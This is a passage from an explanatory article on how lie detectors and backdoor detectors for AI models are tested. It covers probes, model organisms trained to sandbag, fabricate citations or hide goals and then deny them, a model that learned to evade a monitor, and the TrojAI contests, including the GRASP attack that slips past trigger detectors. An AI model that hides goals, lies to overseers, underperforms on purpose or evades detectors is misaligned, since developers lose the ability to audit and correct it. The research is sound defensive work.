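In this comparison, however, a probe could identify the false answers from the prompt alone. The researchers pasted the same honest answers after the persona prompts, so that a flat-earther persona appeared to say that the Earth is round. The AUROC fell to 0.438, slightly worse than chance. Both comparisons used the same false answers with the same prompts, so the whole drop came from the choice of null class.

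The probe's training data have the same flaw, since the instruction is the only difference between the honest and deceptive examples. A probe can do well on such data by detecting something that merely accompanies dishonesty. It might detect disobedience, because developers train models to be honest and a lie breaks that rule. To test this, von Klinski and colleagues asked for answers in a set format and compared correct answers that broke the format with wrong answers that followed it. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, for example, the model might answer "(13)" or "[11]". The AUROC was 0.170, so in 83% of random pairs the probe scored the correct answer as more deceptive.

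A deployed probe would rarely be applied to text in which a flat-earther says the Earth is round, so the 0.438 is a poor estimate of performance in ordinary use. It is more useful as evidence of what the probe measures. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe partly on examples where the prompt instructs the model to give a wrong answer, and its AUROC on the pasted answers was 0.976. They designed this training data to remove the false cues they knew about, but they expect that others remain.

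Their replication also raises a question about how the layer was chosen for the Roleplaying result. They chose it by its performance on role-play lies, as they say the original researchers did, because the usual method of using held-out training data would have picked a very early layer. If the original researchers used the test stories to make this choice, both the 96% and the corrected 73.2% are somewhat inflated.

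### Other kinds of lie

Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model from Google, and tested it on ten sets of lies. Several came from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. The table compares the generic probe with the best of a group of probes, each trained with instructions that describe one type of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure.

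| Set of lies | Generic probe, AUROC | Best specialized probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game (the prompt tells the model to lie) | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down on known facts | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The probe did best on lies the model was instructed to tell, which most resemble the probe's training data. It scored close to chance on sandbagging, whereas the original probe scored above 0.96 on sandbagging in Llama. The two tests used different models and different replies, so a good result for one type of lie in one model may not hold for the same type in another.

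The generic probe's mean of 0.689 weights the ten sets equally. Leaving out the known-facts set would raise the mean to about 0.724, slightly above the 0.721 that Natarajan and colleagues achieved by searching for the best single probe. Choosing which lies to include therefore mattered about as much as improving the detector.

The specialized probes averaged 0.797, but the researchers picked the best one for each set after seeing the test results. An operator could match that only by knowing in advance which type of lie to expect. Probes trained directly on examples from each set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contain enough information to identify nearly all these lies, but the generic probe measures the wrong pattern.

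An AUROC of 0.374 means that the probe usually scores honest replies higher than deceptive ones. Flipping the probe's scores would raise this to 0.626 but lower the AUROC on the convincing game from 0.984 to 0.016. Probes often rank replies backwards like this. In a lie-detection contest run by EleutherAI, an open research group, all five linear probes the organizers tested were significantly reversed on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

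Liars' Bench, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released in November 2025, covers a wider range of reasons for lying. In some scenarios, the prompt tells the model to lie. In another, called Harm Pressure, the user asks a multiple-choice question about dangerous biology and says that a correct answer will help build a bioweapon. If the model answers wrongly after getting several harmless versions of the question right, the answer counts as a lie. Other scenarios use specially trained models, such as one that tailors its answers to the user's gender but denies knowing it. The Goldowsky-Dill probe and an older method based on follow-up questions both had balanced accuracy near chance in many of these settings.

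Kretschmar and colleagues kept the kinds of lie separate, so readers can find the minimum balanced accuracy as well as the mean. The minimum is close to 0.5, but a badly placed threshold can produce that result even when the probe's scores contain information about whether the model is lying.

Some of the labels may also be wrong. Cooney and colleagues had another model check Llama's Harm Pressure answers, and it disagreed with the official answer for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest replies. The effect on the detectors' scores is unclear, because a model that believes a mistaken official answer is still lying when it gives a different one.

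Rowan Wang and colleagues (2025) found that probes of this kind performed poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. A result from one model could not show whether the cause was greater capability or something peculiar to Haiku. Capability now looks less likely, since Cooney and colleagues found that accuracy on prompted lies tended to rise with capability across 31 open-weight models.

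One suspected cause of these failures is training on statements that researchers wrote for the model. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested this by collecting lies that models had written themselves in 12 settings. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to judge whether a reply was a lie, using half of the lie types for training and the rest for testing. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others. A detector trained on models falsely denying that they could draw with text characters also worked when models hid their ability at chess by playing badly on purpose, but detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play.

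A developer could truthfully report either 0.95 or 0.70 to 0.75 for this detector. The higher figure is an average over familiar types of lie. The lower figure better predicts performance on a new type, but only if that type differs from the training set about as much as the held-out types did.

### Doubts about the labels

All these figures depend on someone having labeled the lies correctly. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers often can't tell whether a false or misleading statement is strategic deception. They give three reasons.

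Behavior that looks deceptive may be a reflex. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarize loan applications, rewarding it for favoring certain nationalities and penalizing it when a monitor caught it mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavored countries in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide its reasons, or training may only have linked some nationalities with harsher words. To find out, researchers would have to change the information the model has about the monitor and see whether the summaries change. The same doubt applies to models trained to misbehave after a trigger. Anthropic researchers got AUROCs above 0.99 on such models with simple probes.

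The model may be playing a role. One MASK prompt casts it as a Secret Service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a false assurance, but surrounded it with stage directions about the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers. Like an actor saying false lines, Gemini may not have been trying to fool anyone. The insider trading test has the same weakness, because its prompt gives the model an elaborate character to play.

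The prompt may have changed what the model believes. In a test based on the convincing game, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, Alibaba's model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under questioning and stopped only when given strong contrary evidence or prompts close to a jailbreak. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. If Gemini believed it was Qwen, its claim was an honest mistake, but a researcher who compared the claim with Gemini's usual answer would label it a lie.

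Wrong labels can distort a detector's score in either direction. If a quarter of the supposed lies are really reflexes or fiction, a perfect deception detector will flag only 75% of them. A probe that responds to role-play will score well on role-played lies without detecting deception. In Hopkins and colleagues' data, a review by a stronger model changed about 25% of the labels. They suspect that some of their detectors had learned to respond to a change of persona.

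### Testing for known falsehoods

A detector could avoid the problem of intent by looking for statements that the model believes are false, whatever its reason for making them. Smith and colleagues think this might be promising, since such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception. The detector would miss statements that are true but misleading, but an investigator could try to address this by asking direct questions afterward, so that the model has to either tell the truth or say something it believes is false.

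They add that all three doubts arise in a new form. Training a model to give a wrong answer after a trigger may teach it that the answer is right when the trigger is present. It is unclear whether a line in a story counts as a falsehood. Researchers also have to establish what the model believes when it speaks, but they usually know only what it said in another conversation.

Other researchers agree that the work is slow and easy to get wrong, but think these difficulties are manageable. They argue that for many factual statements, researchers can measure whether a model believes them, for instance by rephrasing the question and checking that the answers agree. They also think it is useful to know when a model has said something it believes is false, even if its motive is unknown. This argument works best for plain facts. It is much easier to establish that a model believes the Earth is round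 than that it believes it has a hidden goal, and lies about hidden goals are the ones a safety team would most like to catch.

Von Klinski and colleagues handle role-play by always measuring the model's beliefs under the ordinary assistant prompt. They ask each question five times, keep the questions the model answers correctly and consistently, and count any later contradiction as a lie, even from a character who would believe it. They argue that a false answer can harm the user whether or not the model meant to deceive. Under this definition, a flat-earther's speech in a novel is a bad case the detector should flag. The operator of a medical chatbot might want that, but for a fiction-writing service the speech belongs in the null class, and flagging it would be a false alarm.

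## Lie detectors tested on models trained to lie

A model that hid a goal from its developers would have learned to lie in training, so it would not need a prompt telling it to. In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, released 13 models that they had trained to misbehave in a specific way and to deny it. Three of the four detectors they tried did much worse on these models than on lies that models were instructed to tell. In October, Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI, a safety research organization, tried a more powerful probe on seven of the same models and got much better scores, though a method without a probe did about as well.

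### Seven hidden behaviors

Researchers had built such organisms before, but Cooney and colleagues doubted that the earlier ones were lying, since fine-tuning may have changed their beliefs or only taught them to give false answers by reflex. They surveyed seven families of publicly available organisms and found none with strong enough evidence of belief. The makers of three families had checked only the behavior. Many of the organisms are also built on Llama 3.3 70B, which often gives wrong answers about itself. When asked about four hidden traits that nobody had trained into it, the ordinary version of Llama confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, compared with 2.5% or fewer for two newer Qwen models from Alibaba.

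The new organisms cover seven behaviors. They start from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

| Organism | Hidden behavior |
|---|---|
| Animal welfare | Dodges requests that could increase animal suffering, such as meat recipes |
| Contextual optimism | Gives uncritical praise to users who seem to be Anthropic researchers |
| Fabricated citations | Invents references when answering questions about AI safety |
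| Self-promotion | Subtly presents itself as better than other models |
| Gender (female) | Assumes that the user is a woman and tailors its answers |
| Gender (male) | Assumes that the user is a man and tailors its answers |
| Math sandbagger | Gets math questions wrong in English and right in other languages |

Seven behaviors in two models would make 14 organisms, but one of them would not lie consistently enough to use.

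To build an organism, the researchers wrote a system prompt that described the behavior and told the model to deny it. Another model wrote about 2,000 questions, some that should bring out the behavior and some just outside its range. Qwen answered them with the system prompt in place, and a third model made small corrections to the answers. The researchers then removed the system prompt and fine-tuned Qwen on the corrected transcripts, so that it would behave as if the prompt were still there.

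Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this probably leaves the organisms similar to models instructed to lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues published samples of reasoning that support this. Before denying that it invents references, the citations organism writes that "the context strictly requires me to deny this behavior when asked", although its context contains no such rule. A model that hid a goal for its own reasons might be quite different internally.

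### Checking that they believe it

The organisms seem to use the beliefs they deny. When one of the gender organisms is asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it reasons that the user is female and writes "je suis allée", the feminine form. When asked directly for the user's gender, it reasons that it knows the answer but should deny knowing it, and then does so.

Cooney and colleagues counted a denial as a lie only if the reasoning before it clearly showed the belief. This reasoning is weak evidence by itself because they had trained the organisms on transcripts that included reasoning, so an organism might reproduce the words without using them to reach its answer. They therefore wrote new questions, unlike the training data, where the hidden belief would matter although nobody asked about it. The gender organisms acted on the trained belief in 60% of cases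 for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6, compared with 49% for an organism from Liars' Bench trained to assume that the user is male. The sandbaggers reasoned about underperforming on 94% of the new math questions. Cooney and colleagues ran these tests for only three of the seven behaviors, so for the other four the evidence of belief is mainly the written reasoning.

For the detection tests, they asked each organism about its own hidden behavior, which produced lies, and about behaviors it did not have, which produced honest answers. For example, a gender organism lies when it denies knowing the user's gender but is honest when it denies knowing the user's hair color. These honest denials are a harder null class than everyday chat because they look just like the lies.

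Questions about hidden behavior also prevent a shortcut that judges can use on trivia questions. EleutherAI gave three AI judges 120 conversations in which a model answered a trivia question with the same apology for not knowing, though in half of them it did know. The judges separated the lies from the honest replies with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, apparently by using their own knowledge to guess what the other model knew. General knowledge doesn't help a judge guess whether a particular model has a secret belief about its user.

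### Four detectors

Cooney and colleagues retrained the Goldowsky-Dill probe for each organism and call it the Apollo probe.

For their own design, the Did-You-Lie probe, the researchers ask the model whether it lied in its last message, and the probe reads the activations at the word "yes" or "no". To train it, they asked each model which country a famous city is in. Some prompts told the model to answer truthfully, some to lie but admit it when asked, and some to lie and stick to the story. Honest models and models that stick to the lie both answer "no", so the probe can't rely on the answer alone.

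An older method, the unrelated-questions classifier, follows a suspected lie with 50 yes-or-no questions on other subjects. It looks for a pattern in how strongly the model leans toward yes or no on each one.

The remaining detector is a language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, acting as a judge. It reads the conversation and the written reasoning, but not the system prompt, and grades its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10. A grade of 8 or more counts as a flag. For the other three detectors, the researchers set the threshold to flag 1% of replies to the everyday Alpaca instructions.

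### From prompted to trained lies

For comparison, Cooney and colleagues used trivia answers that models gave under 64 prompts encouraging lies and 64 encouraging honesty. The table shows medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
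| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge was the most accurate detector on the models trained to lie, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It scored higher on prompted lies by the two original Qwen models, at 0.97 and 0.95.

The size of each fall is uncertain. Cooney and colleagues describe the prompted figures as results for the same base models, but in their model-by-model results the Did-You-Lie probe scores 0.93 and 0.88 on those two models, and the unrelated-questions classifier scores 0.76 and 0.80. The medians may therefore understate the fall for the Did-You-Lie probe and overstate it for the unrelated-questions classifier.

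Some of the lost accuracy comes from setting the threshold on Alpaca, since the Apollo probe still has an AUROC of 0.75. If the probes also flagged 1% of the honest denials, they would catch about 5% of the lies at a balanced accuracy of 0.52 and about 31% at 0.65.

The detectors may score lower on the organisms because of the training or because of what the lies are about. The prompted models lie about trivia, while the organisms lie about themselves. To separate these effects, the researchers gave the original Qwen 3.5 the gender system prompts and tested it without any fine-tuning. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier had balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51, so they fail on this kind of denial even when it comes from a prompt. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training explains its lower score on the gender organisms. The researchers ran this check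 only for the gender behavior.

The Did-You-Lie probe also performed poorly as a baseline for the July 2026 contest that EleutherAI entered. The organizers, Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric, tested a version of it on two datasets and three families of models. Its AUROC averaged 0.565 and ranged from 0.338 to 0.854. The example lies that the organizers gave contestants were mostly short false statements of fact, so the probe's weakness is probably not limited to hidden behaviors.

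### To label a lie, someone must detect it

The judge's 0.82 is partly due to how the researchers selected the lies. The judge reads the organism's reasoning, and the researchers discarded every denial whose reasoning did not show the belief. This excluded lies that the judge might have missed because the organism never wrote down what it knew. On prompted lies by four models that don't write out their reasoning, the same judge had a balanced accuracy of only 0.52 to 0.60.

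This filtering is an example of the circularity that Cooney and colleagues see in all such tests. To prove that a model organism lies, its makers must detect the lie by some method, so the test set will contain only lies that this method can find.

Suppose a model's reasoning reveals 60% of its lies, and a probe catches 70% of those lies and 20% of the rest. The probe's overall detection rate is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, and its worst-case rate is 0.2. A test set filtered by the model's reasoning contains only the lies that the reasoning reveals, so both rates would be measured as 0.7.

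Nobody knows how large this gap is for real probes, or whether there is one. Cooney and colleagues list as an open question whether lies that show in the written reasoning are also easier to find in the activations. Smith and colleagues add that if every labeled lie comes with explicit reasoning about lying, the test can't distinguish a probe that detects deception from one that responds to written plans to deceive. They expect that more capable models may be able to deceive without writing anything down.

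Other kinds of evidence have the same problem. Reading a belief from a model's activations requires an already validated detector. Inferring the belief from the training data is no more reliable because, as Smith and colleagues note, fine-tuning a model on documents that treat a claim as true only sometimes instills the belief. Researchers then have to check whether the model holds the belief in much the same ways as for any other model.

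How much the circularity matters depends on what people want from a lie detector. Cooney and colleagues describe a weak hope and a strong one. The weak hope is that a lie detector will be one useful auditing tool among many, even if it responds to something that merely accompanies lying, such as general misbehavior. The strong hope is that it will support confident claims about what a model believes, such as at least 95% confidence that the model does not believe it has a certain goal. They favor working toward the strong hope because, they argue, the most dangerous models may need to be aware of their goals to pursue them consistently without getting caught.

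Testers who have only the weak hope can largely avoid the circularity by training a model to do something harmful in secret and scoring detectors on whether they help catch it. The testers can see the harmful act, so they don't have to prove what the model believes. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) reports that researchers at a February meeting rated a test of this kind as the most informative of about 30 ideas. In that test, one team trains a model to carry out a secret task, and another team monitors and interrogates it. Nearly all the participants also agreed that a paper on deception detection must explain how its authors know whether the model is lying.

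### A larger probe on the same organisms

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), a collection of 163,016 transcripts. In nearly all of them, a reader can identify the false statement from the conversation or from common knowledge. For example, a model might give a wrong answer and then say "Yes" when the user asks whether it answered accurately. The researchers wanted to know whether a probe trained on such visible falsehoods would also detect a false statement about the model's hidden goal.

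They used the seven Qwen 3.6 organisms from Cooney and colleagues and built an eighth, which secretly promotes a fictional company called Bird Labs. Their most powerful design, the axial probe, is a small neural network that reads activations from six layers at every token of the last exchange. They trained a separate probe for each organism.

The researchers asked each organism about its own goal and about the other organisms' goals. An AI judge that knew the true goal labeled each answer as lying, honest or neither. As in the earlier study, the researchers kept only lies that showed in the written reasoning. They removed that reasoning from the text the organism processed when they ran the probe. Then they added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and scored the conversation twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The final score was the difference between the two.

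For comparison, they used the organism's self-report, which requires no training and measures how strongly the organism favored "No" over "Yes" on the same question. The table gives AUROCs and the share of lies each method caught at a 2% false positive rate.

| Organism | Probe, AUROC | Self-report, AUROC | Probe, lies caught | Self-report, lies caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird Labs | 0.997 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |
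| Animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Contextual optimism | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Fabricated citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Self-promotion | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
| Gender (male) | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
| Gender (female) | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Math sandbagger | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |

The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms. Self-report had a higher median than the probe (0.913 vs. 0.908), a higher mean (0.90 vs. 0.87) and a higher minimum, although the uncertainty intervals for the two minimums overlap. So neither average-case nor minimax evaluation by AUROC favors the probe on these organisms.

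Self-report works because the organisms still partly reveal their lies. Their original system prompts told them to keep denying the behavior under pressure, but not how to respond if someone asked whether an earlier answer was truthful. Smith and colleagues warn that models trained to lie often don't do so very persistently, so asking them works far better than it would on a capable model that was trying to hide something. If a probe does no better than self-report, there is not yet evidence that it would work on a model that answers the follow-up question as convincingly as the first one.

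### A flag and a silence

The detection rates at a 2% false positive rate also help to separate the weak hope from the strong one. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a certain goal, and asks about it once. On the median organism, the probe catches 40% of lies. If it flags the denial, the chance that the model has the goal rises to

(0.2 × 0.40)/(0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.02) = 83%

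If it does not flag the denial, the chance falls only to

(0.2 × 0.60)/(0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.98) = 13%

A flag is strong evidence, which is enough for the weak hope. The strong hope depends on being able to trust the absence of a flag. For that absence to bring the chance that the model is lying below 5%, the probe would have to catch about 79% of lies, which it does only for Bird Labs. If the model resembles the math sandbagger, the chance without a flag is 19.5%, almost the same as before the test. Asking more questions would help if the probe's misses were independent, but a probe that can't detect the lie in one of the sandbagger's denials will probably have trouble with the next.

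These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers set each threshold using the honest answers of the organism they were testing. An auditor with a suspect model would have no labeled answers for setting a threshold.

### What explains the higher scores

The Did-You-Lie probe's 0.65 is not comparable to the axial probe's 0.997, because the 0.65 is a median balanced accuracy across organisms, at a threshold set on Alpaca, and the 0.997 is an AUROC for the easiest organism. Hollinsworth and colleagues made a closer comparison by using the axial probe to score the seven shared organisms against honest answers to control questions. Its median AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. They left the written reasoning in place for this test, so the model's own statement of the hidden goal was in its context.

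Even this comparison mixes several differences.

| | Did-You-Lie probe | Axial probe |
|---|---|---|
| Organisms | Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6 versions | Qwen 3.6 versions only |
| Training data | The organism's own answers about cities | FIBS, mostly text from other sources |
| What it reads | One layer at one token | Six layers at every token of the last exchange |
| Prompt | Asks "did you lie?" and reads the answer | Reads the denial itself |
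| Lies kept | Those whose reasoning shows the belief | Those that an AI judge flags from the reasoning |
| Honest answers | Replies about behaviors the organism lacks | Denials of other organisms' goals that the judge does not flag |

To estimate how much the probe's design contributed, Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained simple linear probes on FIBS, each reading a single layer. Their median AUROCs ranged from 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer. Compared with the best layer, the larger design accounts for about 0.09 of the 0.19 gap, and all the other differences together account for about 0.11. Compared with the worst layer, the design accounts for the whole gap. The researchers identified the best layer from these same results, which favors the simple probe, so 0.11 is close to an upper limit for everything else. They have not separated the effects of the training data, the prompt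 and the choice of organisms.

Probe design seems to matter much less when the probe reads the follow-up question. In that test, all four designs they tried had median AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.91, including a plain average of linear probes at six layers. Self-report also scored 0.91, so a score of about 0.9 on these organisms doesn't require a powerful probe. Cooney and colleagues didn't try self-report, so we can't tell how it would have done with their questions.

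The improvement was also uneven. In the comparison without the follow-up question, the newer axial probe scored about 0.17 higher on the four behaviors other than gender and math, and about 0.12 higher on gender. On the math sandbagger, the hardest organism, it scored about 0.04 lower, at 0.70 against roughly 0.74.

### Did the sandbagger lie?

Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe may be right about the math sandbagger, because the organism may not believe it has a hidden goal when someone asks. They offer two pieces of evidence.

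One detector was an activation oracle, a version of the model trained to answer questions about activations without seeing the text behind them. The researchers gave it activations from each denial and asked whether the assistant had responded truthfully. It too did worst on the sandbagger, with an AUROC of 0.80. At a 2% false positive rate, it caught only 6% of the sandbagger's lies, compared with 13% to 99% for the other model organisms.

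For the other, they put an example of the behavior into the conversation by having the organism answer a math question in English before asking about its goal. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. They take this to mean that the wrong answer cued the organism's knowledge of its behavior, so that its denial became a lie the probe could detect.

This account is possible. Smith and colleagues show that what a model believes can change with its context, and an organism could act on a habit without being able to report it. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the oracle reads activations from the same organism, and its difficulty may mean only that it misses some of the same information as the probe. The oracle also clearly outperformed the probe, by 0.17, so the activations contain some information that the probe missed.

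The added math question could also have raised the AUROC for another reason. The conversation now contains the organism's own wrong answer when it lies, but an ordinary answer on another subject when it is honest. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the probe mainly on statements that contradict something earlier in the conversation, and the new test turns a denial about a hidden goal into such a statement. Adding an example raised the AUROC for all eight organisms, including those whose beliefs nobody had questioned.

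The sandbagger's reasoning also counts against the argument. Before one denial, it writes that it is "indeed trained to underperform on math questions" and must not reveal this. The researchers had accepted reasoning like this as proof of belief when they labeled the lies. They suggest that the wording may partly explain the probe's failure, since this model tends to write "I am trained to do X" where others write "I do X" or "I know X". If the probe fails because of that wording, the denial is still a lie and the flaw is in the probe.

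A developer can improve a detector's worst-case score by narrowing the assumed class after a miss. Removing the sandbagger raises the probe's lowest AUROC from 0.63 to 0.81 without any change to the probe. If researchers may treat each miss as a sign that there was no lie, no result can show that their detector misses lies.

Some labels are wrong, so evaluators need a way to remove them. As safeguards, they can decide what counts as evidence of belief before running any detector, and report the lowest score both with and without the disputed organism. The evidence should also come from something other than lie detectors. For example, they could check whether the sandbagger acts on its supposed belief when nobody asks about it, such as when advising a user which language to ask a math question in.

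### One model with two personas

Cooney and colleagues trained their organisms to have the same hidden behavior in every conversation. But Hollinsworth and colleagues made the Bird Labs organism's goal depend on one line of the system prompt, which says whether the user is an enterprise or a free customer. The organism recommended renting computer chips from Bird Labs in answer to 158 of 159 relevant questions from enterprise customers, but never to free customers. It denied having a hidden goal in both cases.

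With the enterprise line, the probe separated these denials from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.997 and caught 94% of the denials at a 2% false positive rate. With the free line, the AUROC was 0.745 and the probe caught only 2% of the denials, no more than its false positive rate. Both tests used the same probe and the same network weights.

Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that each line brings out a different persona, and that the free-tier persona does not believe it has a hidden goal. If so, its denial is true as far as it knows, so a detector of known falsehoods should not flag it, and the free-tier conversations belong in the null class.

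An auditor who wants to know whether the model will ever promote Bird Labs has a different assumed class, which includes every model with a hidden goal. For that auditor, the same network is an easy alternative under one prompt and nearly undetectable under the other. Bird Labs is the easiest organism in the table only because the researchers knew which line to use. If the auditor asked half the questions with each line, the probe would flag 48% of the denials, but an auditor who used only the free line would learn almost nothing.

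## Backdoor detectors in the TrojAI contests

Cooney and colleagues built the lying models and also designed one of the detectors they tried on them. In the TrojAI program, different people built the models and the detectors. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced the program in 2019 and held contests from 2020 to 2024. Evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half of them with a backdoor, and teams from universities and companies wrote programs to detect the backdoored ones. The best entries often had AUROCs above 0.9, but these scores cover only the kinds of backdoor that the evaluators planted and then admitted to the test.

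### How a round worked

The program was designed for a buyer who receives a finished model from an outside developer and doesn't know how the developer trained it. The program's page, IARPA's *TrojAI*, gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues but treats anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. The attacker needs a trigger that is rare in ordinary use, or users would notice the strange behavior.

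Each round covered one task, such as recognizing traffic signs or answering questions about a text. Evaluators at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and partner institutions trained clean and backdoored models and published some of them, with labels, for practice. They kept the others for a hidden test set and, in most rounds, a separate holdout set. Teams submitted their detectors as self-contained software, which NIST ran on the hidden models without an internet connection. Reese and colleagues explain that the program wanted detectors that worked automatically, and teams could have examined the test models by hand if they had received them.

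The early rounds used cross-entropy as the main score. For each model, the detector gives a probability that there is a backdoor, and its penalty is −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to the correct answer. Overconfident mistakes get large penalties. A detector that always answers 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.69, while one that is 90% sure a clean model is backdoored gets 2.3 for that model. One entry in the August 2020 image round had an AUROC of 0.71 but a cross-entropy of 6.19, about nine times the score from always answering 0.5. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities, and the program eventually made AUROC the main score.

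### Weight analysis

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) notes that *weight analysis*, which never runs the suspect model, needs no knowledge of the trigger or of the model's outputs. In the linear version, the designer lists all the model's weights as one long vector w, subtracts the weights w₀ of a clean reference model, and computes

suspicion score = a·(w − w₀) + b

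Logistic regression fits a and b using models already labeled clean or backdoored. Other teams gave their classifiers summaries of each layer, such as the mean and the largest weight.

The method assumes that the buyer has labeled models similar to the suspect one, and that the attacker's backdoor changes the weights in the same way as the labeled backdoors. Two networks can also behave identically but have quite different weight vectors, because the order of their units is arbitrary. This causes little trouble when everyone fine-tunes the same public model, because the units keep their order. If the attacker trains from scratch, the designer can sort the weights in each layer by size before comparing them, but this discards information about their position.

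Reese and colleagues compared the sorted and unsorted versions on TrojAI image models, which developers typically fine-tune from public ones, and on models trained from scratch for another contest. The table gives AUROCs for some of these.

| Models | Starting point | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, convolutional network | Scratch | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Traffic signs, vision transformer | Scratch | 0.44 | 0.90 |
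| Street scenes, ResNet | Public model | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Street scenes, vision transformer | Public model | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting the weights raises the minimum across all four from 0.44 to 0.80, so a designer who wants the best worst case should sort them. A designer who expects only fine-tuned models should leave them unsorted.

Weight analysis also tends to work less well on larger models. Reese and colleagues suggest that an attacker can spread a backdoor over many small changes when a model has more weights. They caution that larger models also give the classifier more features to fit, so a shortage of labeled examples could explain part of the decline.

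### Trigger inversion

To find a trigger in an image classifier by *trigger inversion*, the detector picks a target class t and alters each sample image x to

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p

where p is a pattern and m is a mask that controls which pixels the pattern replaces. An optimizer adjusts m and p to make the model assign the altered images to class t, with a penalty for large masks. If a very small patch turns almost any image into a "stop sign", the detector has probably found a trigger.

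The evaluators made this search harder by planting triggers that worked on only one class of image. A detector then has to consider every pair of source and target classes, or 9,900 pairs for a model with 100 classes. In one object-detection round, the time limit was ten minutes per model, but several existing methods would have needed 50 hours on average.

Reese and colleagues acknowledge that trigger inversion assumes a consistent and small trigger. The evaluators broke this assumption by using Instagram-style color filters, which change the whole image. For object detectors, they used polygon-shaped patches. ODSCAN, a detector from Purdue University and its partners, restricts its search to polygons, and it led the February 2023 object-detection round with an AUROC of 0.93. Linear weight analysis scored between 0.51 and 0.56 on the same task. The restriction is reasonable for patches that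 someone could stick on a real object, but it builds the evaluators' choice of trigger into the detector.

Language models have too many possible triggers to search in this way, so the same group wrote a program called BAIT that looks for the planted response instead. It assumes the response is a fixed sequence of words. Once a backdoored model has produced the first word of that sequence, it assigns unusually high probability to the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each possible first word and checks whether an unusually probable sequence follows. It had an AUROC of 1.00 in the April 2024 language-model round.

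The evaluators had noticed a similar weakness in their triggers. A model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase after seeing only "mercury". They later planted responses with no fixed wording that changed the meaning of an answer, such as a correct answer that turns into an advertisement for an invented product.

The evaluators were therefore adapting to detectors from one round to the next, as an attacker might, but Reese and colleagues say that they explored advanced attacks only to a limited extent. One of the program's own teams developed such an attack, GRASP, which got past detectors that use gradients to search for triggers. These detectors find triggers partly because a backdoored model's output changes little when the trigger changes slightly, which gives the search a broad target. GRASP makes the target smaller by training the model to respond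 to a narrower range of patterns.

### Backdoors that fail too often to be admitted

The evaluators left another 28,235 models out of the official sets, some for missing the accuracy requirements and others because they were surplus. The requirements were there because detectors often mistook badly trained models for backdoored ones. For the April 2024 language-model round, each trigger in a backdoored model had to work more than 95% of the time, and the model had to reach a minimum score on a general knowledge test.

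An attacker may not need such a reliable backdoor. If a trigger works 20% of the time and the attacker can try it ten times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Planting a less reliable backdoor may also require fewer poisoned training examples, which makes it less conspicuous.

Reese and colleagues tested existing detectors on models that had failed to meet the contest's requirements. In a 2023 question-answering round, backdoored models had to score above 0.75 on a measure of how well the trigger worked. Most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6. The detectors still identified them nearly as well as they identified the official models, and the median drop in AUROC was less than 0.05.

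The April 2024 round had a different result. Four teams had perfect AUROCs on the official test set, but their best detectors varied widely on 12 models whose triggers all fell short of the 95% requirement, and the worst was close to random guessing. The perfect scores were weak evidence even about models like those in the official set, because that set also had only 12 models. If six were backdoored, flagging all six would show with 95% confidence only that the true detection rate was at least about 61%.

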